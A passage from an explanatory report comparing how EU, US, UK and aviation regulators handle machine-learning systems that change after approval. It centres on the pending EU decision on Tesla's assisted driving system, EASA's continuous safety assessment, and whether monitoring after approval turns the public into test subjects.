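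As of early December 2026, the EU-wide decision is still pending. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) reports that the committee will discuss the approval on 15 December "with possible vote". Approval requires the agreement of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system represent 28.6% and don't have to vote in favour. According to TechCentral.ie, Germany supports EU approval and France refuses to authorize the system as it stands. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed further safety-related changes that Tesla must make first.

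A rejection would force RDW to withdraw its approval within six months. Acceptance would require the Commission to adapt the UN rules to Tesla's system, so evidence that the public can't inspect would help shape the rules for other manufacturers.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024. EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The concept paper covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay fixed in service, so it offers no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight. Developers can retrain a model on the ground with data from service, but this counts as a change to the design.

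Under EU aviation law, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. EASA approves major changes, while an approved design organization can often approve minor ones itself. Retraining a network on which safety depends is hard to classify as a minor change.

EASA also expects a "continuous safety assessment". The applicant has to decide which data to record, set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods, watch for events or trends that contradict the design assumptions, and resolve any problems it finds. This is similar to using safety performance indicators in a safety case. For example, if the designers of a landing aid assume that it can detect the runway at a certain distance, the operator would record the detection distance on every approach and act when it falls short too often. Good results confirm that the approved model still works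 as assumed, but the operator can't treat them as approval to install a new model.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Change that needs new approval | Data from service | Can scores replace re-approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Generally, significant changes outside an authorized plan | Certain adverse events; FDA has only recommended monitoring plans, in a draft | Yes, in tests that FDA reviewed with the plan |
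| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Substantial modifications, except changes fixed in advance | Automatic logs, performance monitoring, serious incidents | Only within the changes fixed in advance |
| Automated vehicles under EU and UN rules | Updates that affect approved functions | Serious occurrences and periodic reports | No, but they can support an application |
| Tesla's system in the Netherlands | Updates that affect the approval or its exemptions | Monthly reports to RDW | No, but RDW used operating data for the first approval |
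| Self-driving cars in Britain | Rules still in preparation | Rules still in preparation | Unlikely to suffice alone, as the draft has no numerical targets |
| Self-driving cars in the US | None before release | Crash reports | No approval to replace; NHTSA plans competency tests |
| EU aviation | All design changes; major ones go to EASA | Data that test the design assumptions | No |

FDA's plans and the AI Act's exception come closest to approval by score, but both require the manufacturer to describe the change beforehand. A long, clean operating record doesn't excuse an unplanned change from review under any regime that requires approval.

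### The public as test subjects

Approving a system and then monitoring it in service has a drawback that the table doesn't show. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) studies Regulation 2022/1426 and starts from the premise that laboratory tests cannot fully verify how automated cars will behave in traffic. European regulators responded by limiting where the cars may drive, testing the whole system in scenarios, and moving part of the evaluation onto public roads and into the period after approval. Eriksson argues that this makes the public subjects of "a continuously extended laboratory", and concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainties and that regulators keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after release.

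Regulators would describe the same arrangement as cautious. RDW says that European authorities approve vehicles in advance, after extensive testing, while US authorities check them afterwards. RDW describes monitoring as an additional safeguard that lets it investigate further or impose measures on the manufacturer. FDA justifies its change plans as a way to improve devices step by step while keeping a reasonable assurance of safety.

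Eriksson is right that uncertainty remains after approval. FDA acknowledges that retrospective tests leave some, and for automated cars it is unavoidable because bounding their death rate takes so much driving. A regulator that insisted on certainty would have to keep every automated car off the road, including any that would save lives. Deployment therefore remains an experiment, and regulators can decide how to run it.

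In a medical trial, patients normally give consent, researchers register their plan in advance, and an independent board can stop the trial if too many patients come to harm. Pedestrians can't consent to each car that passes, but the other protections would work on a road. An authority could publish which events it counts, how many would lead it to suspend the approval, and what the monthly reports contain, without revealing any of the manufacturer's code. ETSC is asking for much of this in the Tesla case. RDW already collects the reports, so the main drawback would be the manufacturer's loss of confidentiality.
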